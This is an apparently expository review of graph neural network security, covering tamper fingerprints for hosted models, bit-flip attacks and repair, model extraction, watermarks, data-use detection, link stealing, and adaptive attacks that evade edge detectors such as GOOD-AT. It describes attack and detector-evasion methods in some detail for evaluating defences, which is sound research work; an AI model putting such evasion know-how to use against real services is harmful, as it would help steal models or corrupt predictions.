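The usual way to check a file is to compute a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. A bank that rents a cloud service can't rely on this, because it can't inspect the file the server is using and may not trust the server to report the hash honestly. *Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS* (machine learning as a service), published by Wu, Yuan and colleagues in 2023, proposes checking the model's answers instead. Before deployment, the verifier picks a few fingerprint nodes and records the label that the model predicts for each. Later, the verifier queries these nodes as any customer would and treats even one changed label as a sign of tampering.

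If the service returns probabilities, the check is easy, because almost any change to the weights that affects a node will shift its probabilities a little. A service that returns only labels hides most of these shifts. Suppose the model assigns class A to any node that scores above 0.5, and two nodes score 0.95 and 0.52. If tampering lowers every score by 0.05, only the second node's label changes. The best fingerprints are therefore nodes close to a decision boundary, where two classes have nearly equal scores.

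A verifier who sees only the model's predictions can score each node by $1-p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of the predicted class. The two nodes above score 0.05 and 0.48. A verifier who also has the weights $\theta_j$ can measure directly how sensitive each node is to them:

$$\Phi_v = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(G)_v,\,y_v)}{\partial \theta_j}\right|.$$

Here $y_v$ is the label that the intact model predicts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With the usual loss $-\ln p_v$, the derivative with respect to the predicted class's logit has size $1-p_v$, so low confidence raises both scores. The second score also depends on how strongly each weight acts on the node through its features and neighbours.

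Wu and colleagues tested five kinds of tampering. Three flip one bit in a randomly chosen parameter, a first-layer bias, or a last-layer bias. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its scores. The other two replace the whole model with one trained on a graph poisoned either with Metattack or by adding random edges. The table shows how often a single query detected each change.

| Change to the model | Cora, random node | Cora, by confidence | Cora, by gradient | Citeseer, random node | Citeseer, by confidence | Citeseer, by gradient |
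|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip in a random parameter | 3% | 98% | 71% | 5% | 29% | 59% |
| Flip in a first-layer bias | 95% | 81% | 96% | 73% | 43% | 43% |
| Flip in a last-layer bias | 38% | 100% | 50% | 49% | 13% | 53% |
| Model poisoned with random edges | 34% | 35% | 65% | 41% | 82% | 41% |
| Model poisoned by Metattack | 35% | 60% | 59% | 17% | 24% | 35% |

Choosing nodes by sensitivity usually helps, but on Citeseer a randomly chosen node was better at revealing first-layer flips. Knowing the weights doesn't consistently help either. Some of these differences may be noise, because most of the rates for poisoned models are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that each setting had only 17 attacked models.

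Detecting bit flips in the last layer's biases depends on which classes the fingerprint nodes cover, as well as on how sensitive those nodes are. The attack flips the highest bit of a bias's exponent, which turns 0.1 into about $3.4\times10^{37}$. The model then assigns every node to that bias's class, and any fingerprint node with a different recorded label exposes the change. If the bias was negative, the model never predicts that class again, and only a fingerprint node recorded in that class exposes the change. One fingerprint node per class, or seven for Cora, should catch every flip of this kind, however confident the model was about those nodes. A method that selects nodes only for their sensitivity may pick several from the same class.

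### How many queries are enough

If each query detects a change with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ queries detect it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If queries were independent, three queries that each had a 71% chance of detecting a change would together have a 98% chance. The lowest detection rate for either score was 11.8%, for Metattack on Polblogs using confidence, and at that rate a 95% chance would require 24 queries. Real queries are not independent, because queries on nodes of the same class or neighbourhood tend to miss the same changes, so more queries would probably be needed.

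Wu and colleagues counted how many queries each method needed to detect every attack. They report that their method usually needed fewer than ten, and that the baselines needed two to four times as many. In individual settings, random selection needed anywhere from the same number of queries as their method to seven times as many.

The experiments counted a bit flip only if it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 5%. Such a flip must change the labels of at least about 5% of the nodes, so the 3% detection rate for random nodes on Cora looks too low, and the gain on that dataset may be overstated. The restriction also excludes an attacker who wants one account misclassified. A small change to the weights that affects only a few nodes could leave every fingerprint label unchanged.

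Some services accept a new graph with each query, which lets the verifier design the graph as well as choose the nodes. The method changes the features and links around the fingerprint nodes step by step to make them more sensitive, and rejects any step that changes a prediction. On Cora, this raised the detection rate for Metattack from 59% to 100% with a single query. On Citeseer the rate was also 100%, but an unmodified new graph already reached 99%.

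### Why the fingerprint nodes are random

An attacker who controls the server's answers could recognise the fingerprint nodes and return the correct labels for those alone. The scores are the same for anyone who has the original model and graph, so always using the highest-scoring nodes would give them away. Wu and colleagues therefore draw a random set of candidates first and pick the most sensitive nodes from it. If the attacker answers honestly for $m_A$ of the $N$ nodes and the verifier uses $m_V$ fingerprints, they estimate the chance that the attacker covers all of them as

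$$\left(\frac{m_A}{N}\right)^{m_V}.$$

The formula gives an attacker who answers honestly for 10% of the nodes a one in 100,000 chance of covering all five fingerprints, but it assumes the fingerprints are a random sample, when they are in fact chosen for their sensitivity. Suppose the verifier draws 100 random candidates from Cora and keeps the five most sensitive. An attacker who answers honestly for the most sensitive 10% of all nodes would then cover all five about 98% of the time, because 100 random nodes nearly always include at least five from that group. Drawing only ten candidates reduces the chance to about 0.2%, but makes the fingerprints less sensitive.

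An alarm doesn't identify the altered weights or restore them. If the service stores the graph as well as the model, a changed label could also come from a changed edge.

### Flipped bits in memory

An owner with direct access to the weights can do much more. *Crossfire* (2025), by Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, defends against attackers who flip bits in a computer's memory while the model is running. One technique, RowHammer, flips bits by accessing memory cells so often that they disturb their neighbours.

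The models in these experiments store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping its first bit gives 10000011, which is −125. An attacker can look for the most harmful flips using the same gradients as in training. The progressive bit flip attack (PBFA) repeatedly flips the bit that would increase the model's error the most. The injectivity bit flip attack (IBFA) is specific to GNNs and needs no labels. It picks two sets of graphs for which the model gives very different outputs, then flips bits until the outputs become alike, so the model stops distinguishing between graph structures.

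Crossfire prepares the model in three ways. It first sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero. Attackers tend to choose weights near zero, where flipping the first bit changes the value by a large amount, so many of the weights they alter will have been exactly zero before the attack.

Next, it creates decoys. It selects the neurons with the largest gradients, divides their weights by a factor $\gamma$, and multiplies their inputs by the same factor. The output stays the same apart from rounding, but a change $\Delta$ to a decoy weight now has a larger effect:

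$$\Big(\frac{w}{\gamma}+\Delta\Big)\gamma x = wx + \gamma\Delta x.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the same flip does twice the damage, which makes the decoy attractive to an attacker. The owner keeps the decoys' original values in secure storage and can restore them.

Crossfire computes a 4-byte hash of each layer's weight matrix and a shorter hash of the sum of each row and column. If a layer's hash has changed, its weights have been altered. A single altered weight can then be found where the row and column with changed hashes cross. With several altered weights, the location becomes ambiguous. Two in different rows and columns give four possible positions, and 15 give up to 225.

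If the altered weight is a decoy, Crossfire restores the stored value. Otherwise, it checks whether the weight lies outside the layer's original range. If that range was −50 to 60, a value of −125 is impossible, and clearing its highest bit returns it to 3. This repair can fail. If the original weight was −20, an attack that flips its first bit changes it to 108. Crossfire then clears the next bit, which gives 44, a value that is in range but wrong. Crossfire detects the mistake using the layer hash and sets the weight to zero as a last resort.

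Kummer and colleagues ran 2,160 experiments with GNNs that predict properties of molecules, using six datasets, both attacks and up to 55 flips. They compared Crossfire with two defences from computer vision: NeuroPots, which uses decoys, and RADAR, which uses checksums and sets whole groups of suspicious weights to zero. All three detected nearly every attack, but their repair results differed.

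Under PBFA with up to 25 flips, Crossfire restored the original weights exactly in more than half of the cases and fully restored prediction quality. With up to 55 flips, it restored 98.1% of the original prediction quality. IBFA was harder to undo. After 15 flips, Crossfire recovered the exact weights in 41% of cases and NeuroPots in 5%, although Crossfire still restored more than 99% of prediction quality for up to 55 flips. Averaged over all experiments, Crossfire's probability of exact recovery was 21.8% higher than its competitors'. The results for fewer flips matter most for a deployed model, because inducing even 25 flips would take an attacker hours.

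The decoys may make models more vulnerable before repair. Kummer and colleagues tested Crossfire for this and found no significant increase, but they used a strict threshold of 0.001. Their p-value was 0.005, which would be significant at the usual 5% level.

A 4-byte hash is also short for a security check, with only about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who can compute it might search for a harmful set of bit flips that leaves it unchanged. A longer hash would prevent this with little overhead. Even then, a match would show only that the weights have not changed since the owner hashed them, so it would not reveal a backdoor placed during training.

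### How easily a model can be copied

Copying a model through queries is called model extraction, and the copy is called a surrogate. The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the surrogate and the original give the same label. A surrogate can have high fidelity even if its weights are entirely different from the original's.

In *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), Zhao, Shen and colleagues compared twelve extraction attacks on ten graphs. With a medium number of queries, the strongest attacks reached more than 90% fidelity on most of the graphs. On CoauthorCS, a network of 18,333 researchers, around 300 queries gave a fidelity in the high 80s or low 90s. Most attacks took a few minutes.

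Keeping the graph secret does little to prevent someone from copying the model. Two of the attacks that use made-up graphs averaged 88% and 90% fidelity on the seven homophilic graphs, compared with 84% for the best attack that used real data. A surrogate with a different architecture was less faithful, but the attack still worked. Copying was hardest on Roman Empire, the most heterophilic graph, where the best data-driven attacks reached 77%.

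Zhao and colleagues also tested ways to make the model's answers less useful to a thief. Returning only the top label gave almost no protection, since an attacker can train on labels alone. On Cora, one basic attack reached 93% fidelity when the service returned only labels, 90% when it added strong noise to its scores, and 87% when it rounded them coarsely.

PRADA, a detector of suspicious query patterns adapted from image models, reduced the same attack's fidelity to 42%. But it also cut the protected model's accuracy from about 79% to 40%, so honest customers also got worse predictions. PRADA worked better on Citeseer, where fidelity fell to 34% while accuracy stayed at 69%. The experiments did not include an attacker who spreads the queries over many customer accounts, which Zhao and colleagues leave as an open problem.

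### Proving that a copy is a copy

If copying is hard to prevent, the owner may want to prove it afterwards. A watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner trains into the model, such as giving a chosen answer to inputs with an unusual pattern. It is in effect a harmless backdoor. If a suspect model responds to the secret inputs in the same way, the owner has evidence that it was copied.

A copy of a model often lacks the original's watermark. The table shows how often four watermarks produced the expected answer on the Computers graph, a network of products, averaged over the attacks.

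| Watermark | Owner's model | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 15% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0% |

The Computers dataset has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. A surrogate learns from the protected model's answers to the attacker's queries, so it won't learn the watermark if none of those queries resembles the secret inputs. Some watermarks were unreliable even before the model was copied. On the seven homophilic graphs, SurviveWM had a median verification rate of only 22% on the protected model.

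SurviveWM was designed to survive extraction, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether their test conditions had caused its poor result by repeating the test on one of the original datasets with the original settings. The protected model gave the expected answer 88% of the time, but the median for copies was 6%, below the 12.5% that guessing would give. BackdoorWM did better when the attacker trained a copy with the same architecture on the protected model's full probabilities. Its median was 100% on Pubmed and 70% on Computers, but zero on Citeseer and Roman Empire.

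A fingerprint, by contrast, uses behaviour that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to retrain it. *GNNFingers* (2024), a fingerprinting framework for GNNs, derives a signature from the model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues did not test it, but they tried Wu and colleagues' integrity check as an ownership test. On Cora, copies made by one basic attack agreed with the original on 88% of ordinary test nodes but on only 66% of the fingerprint nodes.

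This is to be expected from the design. An integrity check needs nodes whose labels change at the slightest disturbance, whereas an ownership test needs behaviour that survives retraining and that unrelated models don't share. Agreement of 66% proves little by itself, because an independently trained model for the same task would also agree on many nodes.

*GrOVe* (2023) uses models' embeddings, their internal node representations, to identify copied models. In the benchmark, it recognised 74% of the copies and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the other models. If one suspect in 100 were a real copy, about 65% of the models it flagged would be copies. That is enough to justify an investigation but not to settle a dispute. GrOVe also requires access to embeddings, which a service that returns only labels would not provide. CREDIT, a more recent method that uses a different kind of test, had AUROCs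 of 0.78 and 0.75 on two collections of protein graphs.

### Data used without permission

Dataset owners have a different problem from model owners. A company might spend years finding out which proteins interact, only for a competitor to obtain its graph of those interactions and train a commercial model on it. The company can query the model but can't see how the competitor trained it.

A standard approach is membership inference, which relies on models usually being more confident about examples they trained on. To apply it to a graph, the company would normally have to send the nodes with their links, which are the valuable part. Without the links, the difference in confidence shrinks because the model learned each node together with its neighbours.

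In *GraphGuard* (2023), Wu, Zhang and colleagues solve this by marking the data in advance. Before sharing or storing the graph, the owner changes some node features so that a model trained on them will later react distinctively to the nodes alone. With $G$ for the graph, $\hat G$ for the same nodes without edges, $Y$ for their labels, and $e$ for the node representations of a substitute model $f$, the features solve

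$$\min_X\; \lVert e(G)-e(\hat G)\rVert_2 - \mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat G),Y\big).$$

The first term makes each node look similar to the model with and without its edges, so the effect of training on the full graph is still detectable when the owner sends isolated nodes. The second makes the isolated nodes hard to classify for a model that never trained on them. A model that trained on the marked data should therefore classify these nodes better than one that did not. The owner sends the nodes without edges, receives confidence scores, and uses them to decide whether the model trained on each node.

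On four graphs and four types of GNN, the AUROC was at least 0.999. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method found 74% to 100% of the training nodes on Cora and all of them on the other graphs. Even 74% would be strong evidence about a whole dataset, because among 100 marked nodes, the owner would expect about 74 alarms from a model trained on them and about one from a model that was not.

However, some of the published figures are inconsistent. The model with the 74% detection rate has a reported AUROC of 1.0, but that rate allows an AUROC of at most 0.997. In one comparison on Citeseer, the older method reportedly found 83% of training nodes at a 1% false alarm rate with an AUROC of 0.71, but that detection rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.82. The advantage over the older method is therefore uncertain, even if the marks work well.

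The robustness test was also narrow. Wu and colleagues let the dishonest developer clean up the graph's edges before training, which made no difference because the marks are in the features. A developer who altered or compressed the features might weaken the marks. The method cannot help an owner whose unmarked data have already leaked, and it works only if the service returns confidence scores. A positive result also does not show how the developer obtained the data or whether they knew where it came from.

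If the service provider accepts the finding, *GraphGuard* can also make the model forget the data. The provider builds an artificial graph from the node features and trains the model to do badly on it while preserving its performance on the other data. This lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. In most cases, a membership test afterwards did about as well as guessing, but for one model on Citeseer the test's success only fell from 61% to 60%.

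### Stealing the links

An attacker may want to steal the graph instead of the model. In a link-stealing attack, the attacker uses the model's predictions to infer which nodes share an edge. For example, the people in a transaction graph may have public profiles while the payments between them are secret.

Message passing causes the leak. In a simple model that averages each node with its neighbours, two accounts with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and no neighbours get predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding an edge between them changes both predictions to 0.5. An attacker who knows the profiles can infer from the 0.5s that the accounts have some connection. The inference is less certain on real graphs, where two accounts may also have similar predictions because they share a neighbour or are alike.

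The attack doesn't change the graph or the weights, so a search for false edges, a fingerprint check and a hash comparison would all find nothing. The only evidence is in the query log, where each entry is an ordinary request to classify an existing account. A bank employee reviewing a group of related customers might send the same requests. An operator can look for customers who query unusually many pairs of accounts, but can't tell from the log what anyone inferred by comparing the answers on their own computer.

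The safest protection is to keep private links out of the graph the service uses for predictions. Wu and colleagues point out that existing link-stealing attacks all need predictions from a graph that contains the private link, so *GraphGuard*'s queries, which use isolated nodes, do not expose the owner's edges to these attacks. A fraud model that depends on private links cannot avoid the risk as easily.

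## Attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates were measured on attacks designed without a detector in mind. A detector can do very well against these and still be easy to evade. Suppose a filter protects node $v$ in the worked example by deleting any link to a node whose score differs from that of $v$ by more than 0.35. Since $v$ scores 0.6, the filter deletes both false links to nodes that score 0.1, and the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the filter links $v$ to nodes that score 0.3 instead. The filter keeps these links because the scores differ by only 0.3. Two such links leave the average at 0.52, but three lower it to 0.48, which changes the answer to B.

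The filter only raised the price of the attack from two links to three, but a test against the original attack would have suggested that it made the attack impossible. If $\Phi$ is the set of all graphs that the attacker can produce within the budget, then

$$\min_{G'\in\Phi}\text{accuracy}(G')\;\le\;\text{accuracy}(G'_{\text{tested}}).$$

The defender needs to know the left side, and any one attack reveals only the right. The same is true of detection rates.

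Researchers who study image classifiers learned this some years earlier. As *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* recounts, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could easily get around ten methods for detecting altered images, and Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of nine defences.

### What a fair test requires

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues) gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, its weights, the data and every defensive measure. The tester starts with checks that need little computation, such as reusing attacks on similar models, and then uses gradients to search for harmful changes.

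The search for an attack can fail even when the defence is weak. A hard cutoff, for example, gives no gradient for the edges it removes, so there is nothing to guide the search on those edges. The tester may replace the cutoff with a smoother step during the search, but must measure the damage on the complete defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned the defences, so that poor settings couldn't explain a bad result.

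Testing a detector requires measuring, on the same altered graph, both how much damage the attack did and whether the detector raised an alarm at a threshold fixed in advance. An attack that goes undetected because it does no harm doesn't count against the detector.

### Seven defences tested again

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work. Before running any experiments, they chose one defence from nearly every group, usually the most cited. They took two from the group that cleans the graph before training, because its two most popular methods use unrelated signals. They left out adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked graphs, partly because a proper adaptive poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation.

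| Defence | How it works | How the test took it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | Searched only among edges that the filter keeps |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation | Estimated how much of each new edge would survive |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph along with the model | Attacked several separately trained copies at once |
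| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data | Held the randomness fixed during the search |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Kept the cutoff from blocking the gradients |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Attacked it directly, with almost no changes |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Extended the search beyond existing neighbours |

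The amount of work varied. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer and covered both poisoning and evasion. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks could make up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. For each budget, only the strongest attack counted.

To summarise the global results in one number, Mujkanovic and colleagues compared each defence with a network that ignores edges. If $c(b)$ is the accuracy left after the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a$ is the accuracy of that network, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal, the score is proportional to

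$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db.$$

Beyond $b_0$, the defender would do better to ignore the graph's edges. A score of 0 means the defence is no better than ignoring the edges, and 1 means perfect accuracy throughout. For targeted attacks, the score is the ordinary area under the curve.

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. This is a relative drop in score, so a defence that had scored 0.50 would typically score 0.30. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with the same care, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

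On Cora-ML, global adaptive attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% when they changed 2.5% of the edges before training, and to 9% when they changed 5% at prediction time. Random guessing among the seven classes would give 14%. The attacks linked nodes that already had many links, and those edges mostly affect the large singular values, which the defence keeps.

### What this implies for detectors

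Several edge detectors rely on the signals that failed here. The adaptive attacks on Jaccard-GCN added edges between nodes that shared some features, but these edges joined different classes as often as in attacks on a plain GCN. A detector that flags edges with zero similarity would miss them all. Attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, so a cosine score would probably rank those edges as ordinary. These attacks also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models did, and edge detectors can't find deletions.

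The low-rank signal looks doubtful even apart from SVD-GCN, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can also mainly change the large singular values.

These experiments don't measure detection directly. RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC don't list suspicious edges, and the experiments on filters recorded accuracy, not which edges the filters flagged. An attack that gets past one filter might still be obvious to another kind of detector, since the attackers were limited only in the number of changes they could make and had no reason to avoid other detectors. The results also come from two small citation graphs and assume an attacker with full knowledge, which real attackers rarely have.

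### The argument that hiding is costly

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* that a good enough detector would force attackers to choose between being caught and doing little damage. Models fail on data unlike their training data, so an edge that does a lot of damage must differ from normal edges. A classifier can learn this difference, and the defender can produce any number of examples by attacking their own graph. To get past the classifier, an attacker has to choose edges that resemble normal ones, and these do much less damage.

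On this view, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN failed because each captured only one way in which false edges can differ. *GPromptShield* (2026) repeats the argument.

GOOD-AT, the detector that Li and colleagues built on this idea, starts with a GCN trained on a clean graph. It attacks that graph with PGD, labels the added edges as false and the original ones as real, and trains a small network to tell them apart. PGD samples its edges at random, so each repetition produces different false edges and a different detector. The input for an edge between $u$ and $v$ is

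$$e_{uv} = [\,z_u,\ z_v,\ x_u,\ x_v\,],$$

where $z$ is a node's output from the GCN and $x$ its original features. At prediction time, GOOD-AT deletes an edge if any of its 5 to 20 detectors flags it, and the GCN classifies the nodes of the cleaned graph.

Flagging an edge on a single detector's vote catches more false edges but also raises more false alarms. If each of 20 detectors independently flagged 1% of the real edges, together they would flag 18%. The false alarms seem to do little harm to the predictions, since accuracy on clean Cora was slightly higher with 20 detectors than with five. They would matter more to an investigator who had to check every flagged edge.

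Unlike EDoG and LEO, GOOD-AT also needs a clean graph to learn from. In the main experiments, that graph included the test nodes with their true links, so a defender could have found the false edges by comparing the two graphs. Li and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the test nodes were absent during training and the attacker did not know about the detectors. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, GOOD-AT was 76.0% accurate, compared with 59.3% for a plain GCN.

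### GOOD-AT against an attacker who knows it

Li and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, both with full access to the trained detectors. One discards every edge that a detector would flag and draws a replacement. The other penalises the attack for edges that the detectors rate as suspicious. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

| Model and attack | 3% attack rate | 9% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.3% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
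| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.3% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT, attack discards flagged edges | 82.6% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| GOOD-AT, attack penalises suspicion | 82.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |

As a defence, GOOD-AT held up much better than the seven earlier methods. Without an attack, accuracy was about 85%. At an attack rate of 15% of the edges, the attacker who hid from the detectors lowered the model's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, roughly half the 19-point drop that ordinary PGD caused in a plain GCN. An open attack on a plain GCN could do the same damage as the hidden attack at a rate of only about 5%.

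GOOD-AT failed as an alarm against the attack that discards flagged edges. None of the false edges triggered a detector, even with 760 changes, equal to 15% of Cora's edges. A loss of 9 points with no warning is not negligible, although Li and colleagues describe such attacks as ineffective against a plain GCN.

The published figures are also inconsistent about how much the attacker gains from knowing the detectors. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report that GOOD-AT with 20 detectors reaches an accuracy of only 76.8% against ordinary PGD at 15%, nearly as low as the adaptive result.

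### What has been proved

Li and colleagues say that the trade-off between damage and detectability is a hypothesis they have not proved. They support it with an earlier theory from *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which explains damage by a distribution shift. For each class, the theory uses the KL divergence to compare the average features in the neighbourhoods of training nodes with those of test nodes.

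The theorem concerns a graph with two classes, normally distributed features, and the same number of edges at every node. It shows that adding edges between classes at the training nodes causes a larger shift when there are fewer training nodes. This helps explain where poisoning attacks put their edges. It doesn't establish that every damaging edge is detectable, or that only detectable edges do much damage.

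A weak form of the trade-off needs no experiment. If $S(G')$ is the detector's score for a graph and $t$ its threshold, then

$$\max_{G'\in\Phi,\;S(G')\le t}\text{damage}(G')\;\le\;\max_{G'\in\Phi}\text{damage}(G'),$$

because an extra restriction can never improve the best possible attack. The two sides may be nearly equal, though. When Jo and colleagues bypassed the older statistical tests, the damage fell by at most two percentage points. The useful question is how large the gap is for a given detector.

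A detector also cannot always learn the difference between attacked and normal data. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) tests a detector on pretrained models that work on many graphs without retraining. The detector flags inputs whose internal representation lies unusually far from the clean ones. On GraphAny, it had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary attacks. On ZeroG, its AUROC was only 0.66, and it caught 8% of attacked inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Kumar and Mishra relate this difference to how the clean representations are spread. They vary in about five independent directions in GraphAny and about 73 in ZeroG, so an attack on ZeroG has much more room to look normal.

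The results on GraphAny do support the claim that evading the detector weakens the attack. An attacker who tried to stay in the normal range could reduce the detector to near chance, but the attack then turned only 12% of correct predictions wrong, down from 37%. Attempts to repair the model instead of monitoring it fared worse. One defence cut the ordinary attack's success rate on GraphAny from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who knew about the defence raised it back to 39%.

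### Stronger search

The size of the trade-off also depends on how well the attacker searches. Li and colleagues measured it with variants of PGD, which follows gradients. A gradient estimates the effect of changing one edge by itself, but two changes that each help the attacker alone can cancel out when combined.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for attacks with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. It keeps a collection of candidate attacks, measures the model's accuracy under each one, recombines the best with some random changes, and repeats. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

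The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% without an attack. The attack rate counts only edges around the attacked nodes, and the degree limit restricts how much any node's edge count may grow.

| Attack | 2% attack rate | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gradient attack | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| EvA | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Gradient attack with degree limit | 75.9% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
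| EvA with degree limit | 69.8% | 60.2% | 56.1% |

Keeping to the degree limit makes EvA weaker, but at all three rates, EvA with the limit still did more damage than the best gradient attack without it. A defender who had used gradient attacks to estimate how much hiding weakens an attack would have been too optimistic. Even without the limit, EvA exceeded it less often than the gradient attack did, because EvA spread its changes more evenly over the graph.

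Defences helped only partly. At an attack rate of 10%, a GCN trained to withstand gradient attacks kept an accuracy of 64% against such an attack, but 49% against EvA. Soft-Median-GDC fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges only at a rate of at least 20%, compared with about 5% for many other models.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test EvA against GOOD-AT or any other edge detector, and a limit on degrees is a much simpler obstacle than a detector. The search needs only a numeric objective, so in principle an attacker could add a detector's score to it. However, the standard settings use 1,024 candidates over 500 rounds, which requires about half a million runs of the model. An attacker without a copy of the model would have to send that many queries to the bank's service, where they would stand out.

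### Hiding an attack on one node

All of GOOD-AT's adaptive tests used attacks on the whole graph. The argument is weaker for attacks on a single node, because the theory behind it concerns averages over whole classes of nodes, and a few false edges hardly change those averages.

The extra edges needed to hide also matter less when the attack has a single target. If hiding triples the number of edges needed, a global attacker may have to add 760 edges instead of 250, while someone targeting one account needs three instead of one. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their targeted attacks changed the predictions for virtually all targets, whichever defence was in place, with at most twice as many changes as the target had links. EvA also works well against single targets. In attacks on a GCN's predictions for individual Cora-ML nodes, the gradient attack failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two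 when each could make up to ten changes per node, although the gradient attack did better than EvA when only one change was allowed.

EDoG's own adaptive test, though limited, provides some evidence to the contrary. An attacker restricted to inconspicuous edges rarely succeeded with a single edge.

### Who has run adaptive tests

Adaptive results are most convincing when they come from people with no stake in the detector, because a weak attack makes a detector look more robust than it is. By that standard, the older filters' signals are the best tested. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked six defences designed by others and a seventh, Soft-Median-GDC, that was partly their own work. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) later included SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC in another adaptive comparison. Jo and colleagues did similar work on the statistical tests.

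The adaptive results described so far for learned detectors (EDoG, GOOD-AT, PRAETORIAN, and the test by Kumar and Mishra) come from the detectors' own designers. The same is true of *RGDM* (2026), a defence that adds artificial graph structure before training. When its designers let Metattack alter the graph after that step, RGDM still outperformed the method it builds on. The large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues measures misclassification rather than alarms, so it can't supply the missing independent tests of detection.

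Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their attacked graphs as a quick minimum test for new defences. GOOD-AT scored 0.54 to 0.58 in the evasion tests on Cora, where a model that lost no accuracy would score 0.61. But the collection contains no attack designed for GOOD-AT. In the same tests, SVD-GCN scored 0.30 to 0.35 against the attacks designed for other models, but only 0.02 against the attack designed for it.

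## How detection relates to robustness

Attackers who evaded GOOD-AT's detectors lowered its accuracy by only about nine points, so a system can withstand an attack without detecting it. It can also detect an attack and still give the wrong answer. How detection relates to robustness depends on what the defender does about a suspicious node.

### Five responses

In the worked example, two false links lower the average at node $v$ from 0.67 to 0.44 and change the answer from A to B. The table shows five ways to respond and what happens when each one fails.

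| Response | At node $v$ after the attack | Error on a clean graph | Error on an attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | The model answers B, with a warning | Somebody investigates for nothing | The wrong answer goes out without a warning |
| Refuse to predict | The model gives no answer | An honest customer waits for a review | The wrong answer goes out |
| Purify the graph | The defender deletes the false links, and the model answers A | Real links disappear, and accuracy may fall | False links stay, or real ones disappear |
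| Train a tolerant model | The model relies less on links and answers A | The model ignores neighbours that would have corrected it | The wrong answer goes out without a warning |
| Certify the prediction | The proof fails, because deleting one false link restores A | The proof fails for a correct answer | The proof succeeds for a wrong answer, because the attacker exceeded the budget |

A tolerant model might count a node's own score five times. The average for $v$ after the attack is then 0.51, so the model still classifies it as A. But the same model would misclassify a member of class A that scores 0.3 and has two neighbours at 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.63, and the extra weight lowers it to 0.44.

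An attacker can also exploit refusals. Suppose the model refuses to answer whenever the average is between 0.4 and 0.6. One false link lowers the average at $v$ to 0.525, which is enough to block an honest customer. Changing the label from a model that always answers would take two false links.

### From a detector to a classifier

Many researchers considered detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly, because a model that may refuse an input doesn't have to classify it. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difference in difficulty is smaller than it looks.

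Let $x$ be an input with correct label $y$, and let $f$ be a detector that either returns a label or refuses. The detector is robust on $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered input $\hat x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, returns $y$ or refuses. The first condition rules out a detector that refuses everything. The robust risk of $f$ is the probability that $f$ fails either condition on a randomly drawn input.

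From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier $g$ that always answers:

1. Run $f$ on the input received, $\hat x$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $f$ refuses, search all inputs within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return its label.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

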